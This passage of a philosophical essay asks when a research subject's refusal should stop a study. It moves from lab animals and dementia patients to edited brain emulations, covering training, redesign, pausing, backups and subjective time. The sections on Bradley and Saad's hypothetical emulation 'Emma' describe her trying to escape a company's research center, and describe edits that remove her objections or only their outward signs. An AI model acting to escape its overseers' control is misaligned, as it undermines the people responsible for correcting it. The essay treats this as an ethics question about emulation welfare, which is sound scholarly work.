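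The accounts also differ over whether an animal must be able to anticipate distress in order to object. In *Holding Animal-Based Research to Our Highest Ethical Standards* (2020), Fenton does not require complex awareness. It is enough that a procedure is distressing or that the animal doesn't want to cooperate. But he also requires the ability to anticipate distress. Johnson disagrees, arguing that an animal can object to distress it is feeling now. She also rejects Kantin and Wendler's account as too narrow. She reads it as limiting objection to what an animal is experiencing because of a procedure, which excludes refusal in advance. Kantin's later work does allow children to object to what they expect.

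Suppose a macaque retreats to the back of its cage when it sees a needle, and a rat struggles only after a tube has been inserted. The macaque meets Fenton's condition, but the rat meets it only if it can foresee more discomfort. Kantin and Wendler's account covers the rat, but it covers the macaque only if seeing the needle already upsets the animal. Johnson would count both animals' behavior as refusal.

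Johnson's view seems better than Fenton's, because the rat's distress is just as bad even if the rat doesn't expect it to last. Fenton's condition does screen out reflexes, since an animal may jerk a limb away from a pinprick without wanting anything, but fighting the tube for half a minute is more than a reflex. The ability to anticipate still matters in practice, because an animal without it can't object until the procedure begins to hurt. The same may be true of the mother if she no longer remembers what needles are like.

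### Why researchers might heed an objection

Johnson gives practical, epistemic and ethical reasons. The practical reason is that both an animal's struggling and the force staff use to restrain it can injure the animal, the staff or other animals.

The epistemic reason to honor an animal's objection is that overriding it can ruin the data. Sometimes the animal resists so hard that researchers can't collect any. In other cases the results are misleading because stress changes the animal's body, for example by raising stress hormones and dulling the response to pain in rodents.

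Forcing a procedure on a struggling animal can distort a study's results. Suppose calm mice take 10 seconds to lift a paw from a hot surface and stressed mice take 14. If a technician wrestles with one group to inject a useless painkiller and leaves the other group alone, the drug will appear to add four seconds. Injecting the second group with salt water would make the comparison fair, but every mouse would then be stressed, and the results might not hold for calm ones. A man who fights a blood pressure cuff also gives a misleading reading because he is stressed.

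This reason doesn't apply to every study. A geneticist drawing blood could ignore an animal's screams without harming her results, because the sample would yield the same DNA sequence either way.

Johnson's ethical reason would still apply to the geneticist. She argues that research animals are vulnerable because they can suffer, as all animals can, and because they depend entirely on people who keep them for human purposes. Researchers ought to protect vulnerable subjects, and heeding their objections is one way to do so. She adds that readers who start from animal rights, or from effects on welfare, can reach a similar conclusion.

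### Overriding, training or redesigning

A researcher first has to notice the objection. Prey animals may freeze under stress, predators may become more aggressive, and individuals of the same species also differ. Some mice learn to back into a corner of the cage so that nobody can get them out. Johnson then considers three responses.

| | Practical problem | Epistemic problem | Ethical problem |
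|---|---|---|---|
| Override the objection | Remains | Remains | Sometimes solved, if the procedure benefits the animal |
| Train the animal beforehand | Mostly solved | Partly solved, because trained animals are less stressed | Partly solved, but training can hide what is wrong |
| Redesign the research | Solved | Mostly solved, though researchers may get less data | Solved best, depending on what happens to animals that refuse |

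Overriding an animal's refusal can be right when the procedure treats its disease, much as parents may override a child who resists medicine. Johnson allows that this might hold even if the researchers caused the disease. In that case they may well owe the animal treatment, but they can hardly claim that the study as a whole is for its benefit. She also warns that animals whose objections never make any difference may develop learned helplessness and stop trying to escape. A technician could easily mistake this passivity for calm.

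Redesigning a study can be as simple as letting a rat eat its drug in a gel instead of giving it through a stomach tube. The tube can rupture the esophagus or stomach, and it raises blood pressure and heart rate, which the gel does not. The researchers may have to go back to their ethics committee, which may ask why they proposed the tube.

Researchers can also use only animals that don't object. But if too few are willing, the study may fail, and the willing ones will have taken part for nothing. Johnson suggests finding homes or sanctuary places for the animals that refuse, because a right to refuse does little good for an animal that is killed for using it.

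Her most demanding proposal is that researchers should predict whether animals will object. If they are bound to object at some point, as in tests of poisonous substances, that is a reason not to do the study.

### Why training can hide a problem

Trainers can use food rewards to teach chimpanzees and macaques to hold out an arm for a blood sample. Zoo animals trained to accept routine care show less stress, so training often works as intended. If a macaque learns that the needle is quick and no longer minds it, training has removed the reason for its objection as well as the objection itself.

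But a macaque may also hold out its arm because it wants the grape more than it minds the needle. The needle still hurts as much, but the grape makes up for it. That may be fair if the macaque is well fed and can walk away, but not if the trainer has kept it hungry. The macaque may also hold out its arm because it has learned that resisting is useless, in which case training has removed only the sign of distress.

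Even when training works perfectly, a chimpanzee that has learned to offer its arm will do so whether the syringe contains vitamins or hepatitis virus. Its cooperation is good evidence that it doesn't mind needles, but no evidence about whether it would object to the infection, which it can't foresee and which may be by far the worst part of the study for it.

Johnson also has the broader worry that training could help harmful research to continue. She compares it to Temple Grandin's redesign of slaughterhouses, which reduces animals' fear and suffering on the way to their deaths but also makes it easier for the industry to carry on. A peer reviewer of Johnson's paper insisted that people must care about the animals in laboratories now. That is a good reason to train a macaque that will have its blood taken anyway, but it doesn't show that anyone should take the blood.

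Training can also give animals more choice, for example by encouraging them to explore things they would otherwise avoid. Fenton suggests that if training gives an animal some understanding of a procedure, and not just tolerance of it, it begins to make sense to speak of consent. Researchers can partly check what training has done by leaving the door open, offering the food whether or not the animal takes part, and measuring stress directly. If the animal still comes forward and its heart rate is normal, it probably doesn't mind taking part.

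The same checks would be useful for people. A woman with dementia may hold out her arm because the nurse brings chocolate, or because years of institutional care have taught her that protesting changes nothing. Researchers might be able to edit the objection out of an emulation directly.

### Chimpanzees, dogs and sanctuary apes

*Assessing the Necessity of the Chimpanzee*, a 2011 report by an Institute of Medicine committee, examined whether NIH-funded science still needed chimpanzees. The committee recommended that behavioral and genomic studies use only "acquiescent animals." It considered acquiescence evident in situations where the animals don't refuse or resist and nobody has to threaten them. The committee still expected researchers to anesthetize chimpanzees for some scans and samples. Unconscious chimpanzees can't object to these procedures, though they might resist the anesthetic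 beforehand.

The committee set no such condition for biomedical research, so a chimpanzee could refuse to work on a puzzle but could not refuse to be infected. In 2012, NIH created a working group to put the recommendations into practice. The group pointed out that the less invasive research had to meet the stricter standard, and it suggested one review process for all chimpanzee research.

The working group also redefined acquiescence as voluntary participation "based solely on positive reinforcement training," with no coercion. It wanted primate experts to check how much training the animals had received, "so as to ensure chimpanzee acquiescence." Training is an improvement on tranquilizer darts, but if it could ensure that every chimpanzee cooperated, their cooperation would be weak evidence that they had a choice.

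Neither body's rule had much time to be tested in biomedical research. At the end of 2015, NIH announced that it would stop supporting biomedical research on chimpanzees and send its remaining chimpanzees to sanctuaries (Fenton and L. Syd M. Johnson, *The Ethics of Non-Human Primate Research*, 2016).

Other researchers have let animals leave studies. At Emory University, scientists scanned the brains of pet dogs whose owners had consented. The dogs were unrestrained and could leave the scanner while it was running. The researchers said that a dog assented if it showed no sign of unwillingness, which Johnson considers closer to acquiescence. At two African sanctuaries, chimpanzees and bonobos took tests that compared their development with that of children, and they could end a test or leave the area at any time. Farm Sanctuary in New York requires its animals' "consent," meaning that they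 take part voluntarily and that researchers watch their body language.

These studies show that researchers can let animals end a procedure, as when a dog walks away from a scan, and still learn something. They provide much less evidence about whether the practice would work in toxicology, because a dog that has already swallowed a drug can't end its exposure by leaving.

### The case against a general veto

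If animals could veto research, much of it would end. Arnason thinks requiring acquiescence would severely limit animal research, and Johnson accepts that her own proposal would rule out a lot of it, even on a conservative estimate. People could suffer as a result. The Institute of Medicine committee reported that safety tests in chimpanzees had stopped several antibody drugs before they reached human trials. In rare cases, antibodies that had not gone through those tests caused severe reactions in people.

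Johnson replies that animal research is less useful than promised, citing estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of animal studies lead to successful treatments for people. But another reviewer of her paper noted that such failures also have causes unrelated to animals, and she doesn't show how many are due to stress. A test that stops a dangerous drug is also useful, even if it doesn't lead to a treatment. Her reply is more persuasive where other methods are available, and the same committee found that most biomedical research on chimpanzees at that time was unnecessary.

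Critics can also argue that animals need limits on harm more than they need a veto. A rabbit that freezes, a mouse with a slow-growing tumor and a macaque that has learned to hold out its arm may all suffer without objecting. A limit on suffering would protect all three without anyone having to decide whether freezing counts as an objection. Tom Beauchamp and David Morton have proposed excluding all research that causes significant suffering. But Arnason notes that capping harm at the minimal level that usually applies to children would end most animal research, whereas EU law sets the limit much higher, at severe and prolonged pain or distress.

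Researchers can both set limits on suffering and heed objections. Rules for research with children often combine the two, and the same reason applies here, since a committee can't know in advance which macaque will be terrified. A limit also permits any suffering below it, even if the researchers could easily have avoided it by switching to a gel. For rodents and fish, strict limits would probably prevent more suffering than a veto, partly because their objections are so easy to miss, but heeding the objections that researchers do notice would prevent some of the rest.

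### What follows for people

If the rat's struggling gives the technician any reason to stop, the mother's struggling also gives the nurse a reason to stop. The mother understands at least as much as the rat, and her distress matters at least as much. The nurse therefore can't dismiss her objection solely because she lacks competence. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that the rat's struggling matters at all, but few people who accept rules against needless suffering in laboratories could consistently deny this.

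The argument doesn't show that she has a veto, because defenders of the capacity-based model can also count her distress as a harm. Defenders of the distress-based model must also claim that minding a procedure is enough to refuse it.

The chimpanzee that calmly turns away from the puzzle would support that claim more directly. If its refusal counts, a preference can matter even without distress or any idea of what research is. But Arnason leaves open whether a preference has moral weight of its own in a creature that can't reflect on its reasons. People who doubt that it does won't conclude anything about the mother from the chimpanzee, though they may think she can still reflect on her reasons.

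Researchers usually justify overriding an animal's refusal by giving animals a lower moral status than humans. Arnason argues that without this difference, nobody could justify the current practice of letting scientific benefits outweigh an animal's welfare. That justification doesn't apply to the mother, so anyone who wants to override her refusal needs a different one, such as her daughter's authority to decide or a benefit to the mother herself.

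A technician who responds to a rat's struggling by giving its dose in a gel instead of through a tube has taken the struggling seriously without ending the study. A nurse does something similar when she offers numbing cream to a participant who lacks decision-making capacity and has pulled away from a needle. How much the participant's objection counts is still disputed, and people who agree that the nurse should offer the cream may still disagree about what she should do if the participant pulls away again.

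## Whether an edited emulation's distress or refusal counts as an objection

People can reasonably doubt that a brain emulation would feel anything, whereas hardly anyone doubts that a struggling rat feels the tube in its throat. As of late 2026 nobody has emulated a human brain, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first one in the next few decades, not the next few years. Progress has mostly been in small animals such as worms and fruit flies, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage.

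There seems to be no published rule on objection by emulations. The closest is a list of rights for fully conscious, human-like emulations, which a journalist proposed in 2010 and repeated in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* The list includes a right not to be experimented on, which would end the research, and a right not to have one's source code manipulated against one's will. The second right is hard to apply if the manipulation can change what the emulation wants.

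### Why an emulation might deserve protection

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. Researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, they shouldn't pinch an emulated mouse's tail either. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be cautious.

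An edited emulation no longer matches its original, so the principle needs adapting. One natural extension is to compare the emulation with a person whose brain has changed in the same way. If researchers damp the circuits that produce fear, for example, they would compare it with a patient who has damage to those circuits. Such a patient can still suffer and refuse things, so the edit gives researchers no reason to stop applying the principle.

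The principle doesn't settle how much a refusal should count. Researchers who treat an emulated mouse like a mouse may still override its struggling, as laboratories do every day. If they treat an emulated human like a human research participant, they face the same dispute over objection that now divides ethicists and lawmakers.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) gives a reason to be more careful with emulations than with most people. He borrows a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from the other person, who is free to withhold it. He calls this extreme vulnerability. It is less extreme if more people could supply what she needs, if she needs it less, or if rules limit the other person's discretion.

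An emulation depends almost completely on others. Anyone with access to the computer it runs on could erase it or change its mental states, and it may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive. Chomanski compares this to a device implanted in someone's body that lets another person alter her intelligence and moods, or kill her, at the press of a button. Small children also depend on others for survival, but an emulation might always be this dependent, even with the mind of an adult. He argues that whether anyone may create such a being depends on what the people with power over it can be expected to do.

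His account also bears on refusal, though he doesn't apply it that way. The boy who crawls under a chair makes the nurse's job harder, and a macaque can bite, but an emulation can't pull its arm away if the researchers control the arm. It can decline to answer questions, though they could reset it to the moment before it declined and ask again in a friendlier tone. After a hundred attempts, it would remember only the last one. Largent and colleagues warn against cajoling people with dementia, and resets would let researchers cajole an emulation as many times as they liked.

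### What editing can do to a mind

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants her to be safe and useful, so it tests her in virtual situations, erases her memories and adjusts her until she makes the choices it wants. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this could wrong her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

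Brainwashing and stunting are the harms most closely related to editing. When Emma starts to believe that humans shouldn't dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief, bypassing the ordinary ways she forms beliefs. It also limits her ability to improve herself or change her values, for reasons that don't benefit her. Editing can make her suffer as well, for example by leaving her confused or mentally impaired.

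Bradley and Saad argue that a company cannot defend its edits by pointing to abilities it improved, because choosing which of a person's capacities to enhance or stunt is a variation on the same wrong. That seems too strong when the emulation understood and wanted the edit, since people may choose surgery or drugs that alter their minds. Their argument is more persuasive when the company makes the choice for its own purposes.

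Asking for Emma's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the company would have to engineer her consent using the same process that requires it. Her psychology also changes so much during that process that agreement at one point doesn't guarantee agreement later.

Bradley and Saad conclude there is a strong presumption against this treatment, but they don't claim that ethical treatment is impossible. Their argument concerns making AI systems safe, which they think would require deceiving Emma on a large scale. Researchers running a memory experiment could be honest about what they were doing, so only part of the argument applies to them.

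### The case that there is nobody to object

Much of the case for protection depends on *functionalism*, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do. On this theory, software with the same causal organization as a brain would have the same mental states. The theory may be false. Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022) argues against the prospects of whole brain emulation. Chomanski reports that Mandelbaum raises the possibility that consciousness depends on the way neurons exchange information between electrical and chemical formats, and that our particular neural hardware is essential to it. If so, an emulation that copied only the brain's organization could feel nothing.

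A faithful emulation would protest whether or not it felt pain, because it reproduces the chain of causes that leads from a painful stimulus to the word "stop". Functionalists and their opponents expect the same behavior, so begging or screaming can't show whether the emulation feels pain. When a human participant who lacks decision-making capacity pulls her arm away, observers may disagree about what is upsetting her, but they don't have to ask whether she can be upset.

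Less faithful models give even weaker evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a *simulation*, which has to match a brain's outputs but not the internal causes behind them. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If such a model wrote "please leave me alone", it might only be reproducing the way the diarist complained. The digital twin described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) would probably be a simulation too. The researchers plan to train it on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, and brain imaging of this kind can't resolve individual neurons.

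An observer would also need to know which part of the software had produced a sign of distress. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks, cleans its head and eats, and the press wrote of uploading consciousness. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) examines how much of the fly's behavior comes from the measured structure of a fly's brain and how much from code the engineers added. The article describes a 2024 model of the fly brain that took only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons from a map of the brain. Its builders predicted or assigned everything else, and gave every neuron the same firing threshold. If a virtual human flinched, the flinch might come from the brain model or from an engineer's assumptions about how bodies move.

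Bradley and Saad reply that uncertainty does not justify proceeding. They argue that it would be wrong to put coma patients who are probably conscious into states that would hurt them if they were conscious, even if they turned out not to be. They think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50 percent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 percent. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, and someone convinced that consciousness needs living cells will reject the 1 percent minimum.

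The 1 percent figure also matters less in a single experiment than in the case of Emma, who exists in many copies and goes through many lifetimes of processing. If an emulation spends an hour in apparent distress and has a 1 percent chance of feeling it, the expected harm is 36 seconds of distress. At 50 percent, it is half an hour. If researchers run 10,000 copies for an hour each, the expected harm at 1 percent is 100 hours. So a person who thinks emulations are very unlikely to feel anything has only a small reason to stop one session, though the reason for finishing it may also be small.

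### One refusal under four approaches

Suppose a woman agrees, before she dies, that researchers may emulate her brain to study memory. (Mapping a brain at the level of synapses currently requires slicing it up after death.) The emulation passes a capacity test and also agrees to take part. Every day it spends an hour learning a list of 30 words, and the next day it remembers about 12 of the words. The researchers then edit it to improve its memory, and it remembers 27.

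Two weeks later, it refuses as soon as a list appears. "No more lists," it says. "You've had me doing this for years." It fails a second capacity test because it can't tell the present session from the ones it remembers and doesn't understand that it's allowed to leave the study. It still enjoys talking to the researchers about gardening.

Nobody seems to have published an application of the human rules to a case like this. If people extended them, and assumed that the emulation might have experiences, the results would look like this:

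| | What the researchers must find out | What happens to the session |
|---|---|---|
| Any-sign rule | Whether the emulation appears to object | It stops |
| Distress-based model | Whether it finds the session distressing or unwelcome | It stops, unless they can fix what is bothering it |
| Capacity-based model | Whether it can understand and assess the study | The refusal doesn't settle the matter, and a surrogate decides |
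| Direct-benefit exception | Whether the session offers it an important benefit unavailable elsewhere | It stops, because the lists serve only the research |

Under the any-sign rule, the failed capacity test makes no difference. If the researchers followed the English distinction between stopping an act and withdrawing a person from the study, they would put the lists away but could go on talking about gardening. The rule would also cover further editing, since English law lets a person object to anything done to her. But the emulation can object to an edit only if it knows about it, and the researchers could make one while it was switched off.

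The argument from supererogation supports the distress-based model here too. The emulation has no duty to learn word lists for science, and it doesn't want to. If it only dislikes the typeface, the researchers can change the typeface, but they can't continue if the emulation still refuses.

Defenders of the capacity-based model have a better case here than with most patients, because the emulation agreed to the study while it was competent. If the researchers had warned it that the edit might leave it confused and irritable, and it had told them to carry on anyway, a surrogate could reasonably give that instruction a lot of weight. But the emulation had no idea then what it would be like to remember every session in full, and the surrogate would also have to treat its present distress as a harm.

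Choosing the surrogate is difficult. The woman's daughter may know what her mother would have wanted, but the emulation may not be her mother, and the daughter may be unable to bear hearing it speak. The woman's own consent may not settle the matter either, because if the emulation is a different person, she agreed to an experiment on somebody else.

The direct-benefit exception matters if the edit is a treatment. Suppose the woman had early Alzheimer's and the emulation inherited her failing memory. The researchers might claim that the edit benefits the emulation and that they need a few lists to check that the edit is working safely. The exception requires that the benefit be unavailable outside research, which rules out many cases for human patients. This condition would rule out almost nothing for an emulation that exists only in a laboratory, because everything it receives comes from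 there. A board that extended the exception to emulations would need a stricter condition, such as good evidence that the treatment works and an outside judgment that the emulation needs it.

### When the edit causes the refusal

If the emulation never refused before the researchers edited it, that is good evidence that the edit caused the refusal, but it doesn't show that the refusal is mistaken. Similarly, if a man starts complaining about the noise at his day center because he got a hearing aid, his complaint can still be accurate.

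Something similar may have happened to the emulation. Before the edit, its memory of each session faded within a day or two, so the next one seemed fairly fresh. Now it remembers 14 hours of word lists in detail. It wrongly believes the sessions have gone on for years, but it could still be right that it has had enough. Improving its memory may even have given it a better basis for refusing than it had for agreeing.

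Other edits could cause a refusal without giving the emulation any reason for it. The researchers might have disturbed a circuit that produces fear, so that a list of words now frightens the emulation as much as a fire would. Bradley and Saad's complaint about brainwashing suggests a way to tell these cases apart, although they don't use it for this. A refusal that comes from remembering the sessions arises in the ordinary way, from experience of the thing refused, while one that comes from a disturbed fear circuit bypasses experience.

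The researchers could change the sessions to try to tell whether the emulation is objecting or the edit is causing the refusals. If the emulation refuses lists but enjoys talking about gardening, it is objecting to something in particular, as the Dutch code on resistance requires. If it has refused everything since the edit, including a greeting, the lists are probably not the cause. The researchers could also run an unedited copy through the same sessions, but that would subject a second emulation to them, and if the copy didn't object, the result would only confirm what they already suspected about the cause.

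A refusal is a reason to stop even if it comes from misplaced fear. The mother is just as frightened if she has mistaken the nurse for a thief. If an emulation can feel fear and is afraid of everything, it may be worse off than one that is only tired of lists, and showing it more lists is unlikely to help.

### When the edit prevents a refusal

An edit can also take away an emulation's ability to object. At first, Emma tells the company she would prefer to leave its research center, and tries to escape. After many rounds of editing, she rarely tries. Someone who met her only after the edits could easily take her for a contented worker.

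The company could unintentionally make an emulation unable to express its objection. If researchers try many versions of an edit and keep the ones that cause the least trouble, they will keep both versions in which the emulation doesn't mind the sessions and versions in which it minds but can't express it. Bradley and Saad point out that the company has an incentive to prevent the *appearance* of suffering, which is often easier than preventing suffering.

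If an edit removes an emulation's ability to complain, its silence is no longer evidence that it doesn't mind its sessions. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an unedited emulation minds them, and that it would complain nine times out of ten if it did and never if it didn't. If it stays silent, the chance that it minds falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4 percent. After the edit, it would be silent either way, so the chance stays at 30 percent.

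A lack of outward signs is also a problem for less complete systems. According to Discover Magazine, the legal scholar Hank Greely worries that brain surrogates, such as lab-grown brain tissue, have no body through which to communicate distress, whereas an animal's body can communicate at least some kinds. In the talk Gizmodo covered, Sandberg likewise warned that some emulations may be unable to express their wishes.

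Asking the emulation whether it minds, as Kantin recommends for children, helps only if the edit hasn't changed how it answers. Trainers can teach a macaque to hold out its arm by rewarding it with a grape, but an editor could make an emulation say "I don't mind" without offering it anything. That answer, however cheerful, would then be no better evidence of willingness than silence.

Researchers could test whether the emulation can still refuse by offering it something harmless that it always turned down before the edit, such as an hour of accordion music, and making it easy to decline. If it accepts the music and everything else they offer, they should put little trust in its acceptance of the word lists. The test isn't conclusive, because the edit may have changed its taste in music, or may have left it able to refuse the music but not the lists.

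Researchers could also monitor an emulation's internal activity, which they can observe in more detail than any patient's. Bradley and Saad consider looking for states that correspond to pain in humans, but they add that an emulation in training could spend long periods in states outside the normal human range, where nobody knows what to look for. Edited emulations may present the same problem. Monitoring could reveal distress that an emulation can't express, but failing to detect distress wouldn't rule it out.

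If none of these checks is reliable, an emulation that can't object is much like a sedated patient, who depends on limits on what researchers may do to him. Clinicians sedate a patient for his own care, but editing an emulation to stop its complaints and get cleaner data has no such justification. A committee should treat the loss of the ability to object as a harm in itself.

### Who judges competence

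An investigator who wants Frank to stay in a drug trial has a motive to conclude that Frank can't assess the information, but can't make him less able to assess it. An experimenter working with an emulation can choose a hard test and also make an edit that causes the emulation to fail it. On the capacity-based model, the emulation's refusals would then lose their authority because of something the experimenter did.

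The model's defenders should want to prevent this. If a researcher sedated a man and then dismissed his protests because he was too drowsy to understand the study, nobody would accept the excuse. The same principle, extended to emulations, would stop an experimenter from relying on an incapacity that she or her colleagues had caused. It would apply even if the incapacity was an accidental result of the edit, since she would still benefit from it.

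The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by Gizmodo, compares building the first conscious machines to engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study them. He hopes no ethics committee in the democratic world would approve such a study, and he notes that the machines would have no representatives on any committee. His comparison fits edits meant to impair an emulation better than it fits attempts to improve its memory that go wrong.

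An independent assessor could test the emulation before and after the edit, with a pass mark that the team can't change. Chomanski would doubt that this is enough, because he thinks overseers are as imperfect as experimenters and finds little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects effectively. He has similar doubts about Sandberg's suggestion that emulations should have legal protection or own the hardware they run on, because the same kinds of people would have to enforce it.

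Chomanski suggests that emulations that earn money could pay competing companies to protect them, and switch companies if one did a bad job. This wouldn't help the emulation in the memory study, which can't understand that it may leave and probably couldn't choose a company either. Chomanski accepts that the idea fails for emulations of animals, which can't sign contracts, and proposes that outsiders could sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. That could extend to a human emulation that has lost capacity, though he admits it would also give the outsiders a financial interest in finding abuse.

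His skepticism about overseers is a reason to prefer rules that are easy to check. An inspector enforcing the capacity-based model would have to decide whether the emulation had understood the study and whether the test was fair. Under the any-sign rule, she could often just check a log to see whether the session continued after the emulation said no. An experimenter could tamper with the log or edit out the refusals, so the inspector would also need a record of the edits.

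### Whether the refusal is a malfunction

Engineers might say that this takes a software fault too seriously. Their edit to improve the emulation's memory had a side effect, so they should correct the edit and carry on. Medicine offers some support for this view. If a patient became hostile after his doctors changed the settings of his brain implant, they would adjust the settings, and he might thank them for ignoring what he had said in the meantime.

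But the engineers need a standard for what counts as a fault. If the standard is the original brain, the improved memory departs from it as much as the refusal does. If the standard is what the engineers wanted, any refusal they didn't want is a fault, and an emulation could never object to anything. They need to show that something has gone wrong *for the emulation*, such as constant fear or an inability to tell past from present. In the memory study, they can show that the emulation can't tell past from present, but its capacity for boredom, which the lists trigger, may be working normally.

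A real malfunction can also hurt. After a nerve injury, a man may feel severe pain from the touch of a sheet. His nervous system is faulty, but he still has a good reason to want the sheet off. Similarly, tracing an emulation's distress to a malfunction doesn't rule out that the emulation feels it.

To make the repair, the researchers would again edit an emulation that has just refused to cooperate. If it then stops refusing, they may have removed the cause of its distress or only its ability to complain. The sessions would run equally smoothly in both cases. The company Bradley and Saad describe handles Emma's unwanted choices this way, and the method would work just as well on choices she had good reason to make.

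So the reply may justify repairing some emulations, but not continuing the session in the meantime. A nurse who is sure that a patient's agitation is a symptom still puts the needle down before looking for the cause. Researchers who suspect a faulty edit can likewise stop the session while they investigate. Whether they should then pause the emulation, restore an earlier version or leave it running is a separate decision.

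When researchers consider repairing an edited emulation, they could ask whether they would still do it if the study were already over. If the edit has left the emulation terrified or badly confused, they should want to help it even if they will never test it again. If they would not make the repair once they had their data, the repair is for the study, and the emulation's refusal should stand.

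## Pausing, restoring or continuing an emulation that objects

When the mother leaves her study, she goes on living in her care home, but the emulation in the memory study has no life outside the laboratory to return to. If its researchers followed the English rule and withdrew it "without delay", they could do so in at least four ways.

| | What the researchers do | What happens to the emulation that refused |
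|---|---|---|
| End the session | Put the word lists away and leave it running in the laboratory | It gets what it asked for today, but the lists may be back tomorrow |
| Pause it | Stop the computation and save its exact state | It experiences nothing until somebody restarts it, then carries on mid-thought |
| Restore an earlier version | Replace it with a version they saved before the edit | It loses everything since the save, or it ceases to exist |
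| Let it run on | Move it, edit included, to a computer outside the study | It leaves with its memories and with whatever the edit did to it |

Letting the emulation keep running is closest to what a human participant gets, but it is also the most expensive option, because the emulation needs hardware, company and, if it can't tell past from present, somebody to look after it. In Live Science's interview, Sandberg says that early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge quotes his worry that laboratories could end up with many such "patients", none with a realistic chance of a cure. A team that can't afford to keep an emulation after it leaves the study isn't really offering it the chance to leave, so teams could set money aside before they make the edit, much as Johnson wants sanctuary places for animals that refuse.

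Some emulations would have even less to go back to if they stopped. In Bradley and Saad's example, the company lets Emma create copies of herself that last just long enough to solve part of a problem. If one of these copies asked to stop, ending its work in the usual way would also end the copy.

### Pausing

Ordinary human research has no exact equivalent of pausing an emulation, but surgery offers a rough one. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes a hypothetical patient facing an operation that would leave the brain inactive for an hour. The patient has read that consciousness emerges from the brain's activity, and fears that a mind can't come back once that activity stops. If that fear is mistaken, pausing an emulation should also be safe, provided the saved state is complete.

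A pause prevents further distress but doesn't relieve existing distress. An emulation that was terrified when the computation stopped will be just as terrified when it restarts, so the researchers should at least remove the word list first. A pause can also last forever, and an emulation that is never run again is hard to tell from a dead one. This may be why BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

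The great advantage of a pause is speed. Suppose researchers run an emulation at 100 times human speed. It refuses a list, and the software alerts a reviewer, who takes an hour to respond. By then the emulation has experienced 100 hours, a little over four days. If the lists kept coming, it has spent that time refusing them without a response. If the reviewer were away from five on Friday until nine on Monday, the emulation would wait nearly nine months. Even if a technician reacted in 36 seconds, it would wait an hour.

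The software has to pause the emulation at the first sign of objection and then call a human reviewer. The reviewer can take a week, and the emulation won't experience the wait. This removes one reason to hurry the inquiry, but time still passes for people the emulation may care about, such as a daughter.

Not everyone would count the reviewer's lunch as 100 hours of suffering. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that a pain isn't worse merely because it feels longer. In one of his examples, a computer replays the whole life of a woman called Simone at different speeds, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each replay feels the same to her, so many people conclude that the speed makes no difference to how well her life goes.

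Mogensen disagrees. He compares two minds in the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two, where neither remembers more than the last few milliseconds. No moment of the longer pain feels different from a moment of the shorter one, yet the longer pain is surely worse. On his view, an hour of pain in a mind running at 100 times human speed still counts as one hour.

Defenders of subjective time reply that we measure happiness and suffering by how the subject experiences them, so we should measure time that way too. The essay *The Subject in Subjective Time* argues that this reply is insufficient by itself, partly because it doesn't explain what subjective time is.

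There is a case for an automatic pause whether or not the badness of pain depends on its subjective duration. Mogensen accepts that anticipation and attention can make pain more intense, and an emulation with four days' worth of thoughts has plenty of time to dread what is coming. Its refusal also matters for reasons other than pain, and 100 hours is a long time to ignore it. Slowing the emulation down, unlike pausing it, helps only if subjective time counts. At a hundredth of human speed, a 100-hour wait would contain one hour of experience, which would then be a great improvement.

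### Going back to a saved state

Since the edit seems to have gone wrong, the obvious remedy is to restore the previous day's version, which is competent, has an ordinary memory and has no complaints. This would also suit the researchers, which is a reason to examine closely how restoration would affect the emulation that refused.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, a conscious robot called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a new Shriya arrives with memories from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake her knitting course, but this seems more like amnesia than death. If the last backup dated from when she was five, it would be much more like death. The essay suggests that death might become a matter of degree.

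Sandberg makes a similar argument in Live Science. He thinks death is bad partly because it irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity, so an emulation that loses only its memories since the last backup suffers a "partial death" that doesn't seem as bad. Restoring the emulation in the memory study would erase about two weeks of its memories. It would probably be glad to lose some of them, such as the 14 hours it spent on word lists.

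*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) sets out a more permissive view, on which deleting one copy of an emulation while others exist is at worst like damaging property. On this view, deleting the last copy is like murder because it deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. But backups from before the edit don't contain the past two weeks, so the emulation that refused may itself be a last copy. Losing those two weeks could matter to the emulation even if society would not miss them.

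Others think restoration could end a person's existence. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having memories erased, but they regard the wholesale deletion of Emma's copies as the destruction of many distinct people. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes a writer named Cerullo, who thinks identity can branch into several copies, each continuous with the original. On that view, the pre-edit emulation continues in both the edited and restored versions, but the edited version's branch ends because the restored version doesn't continue it.

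These disagreements are unlikely to end soon. Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading raises no harder questions of identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers already discuss, and they still disagree about those.

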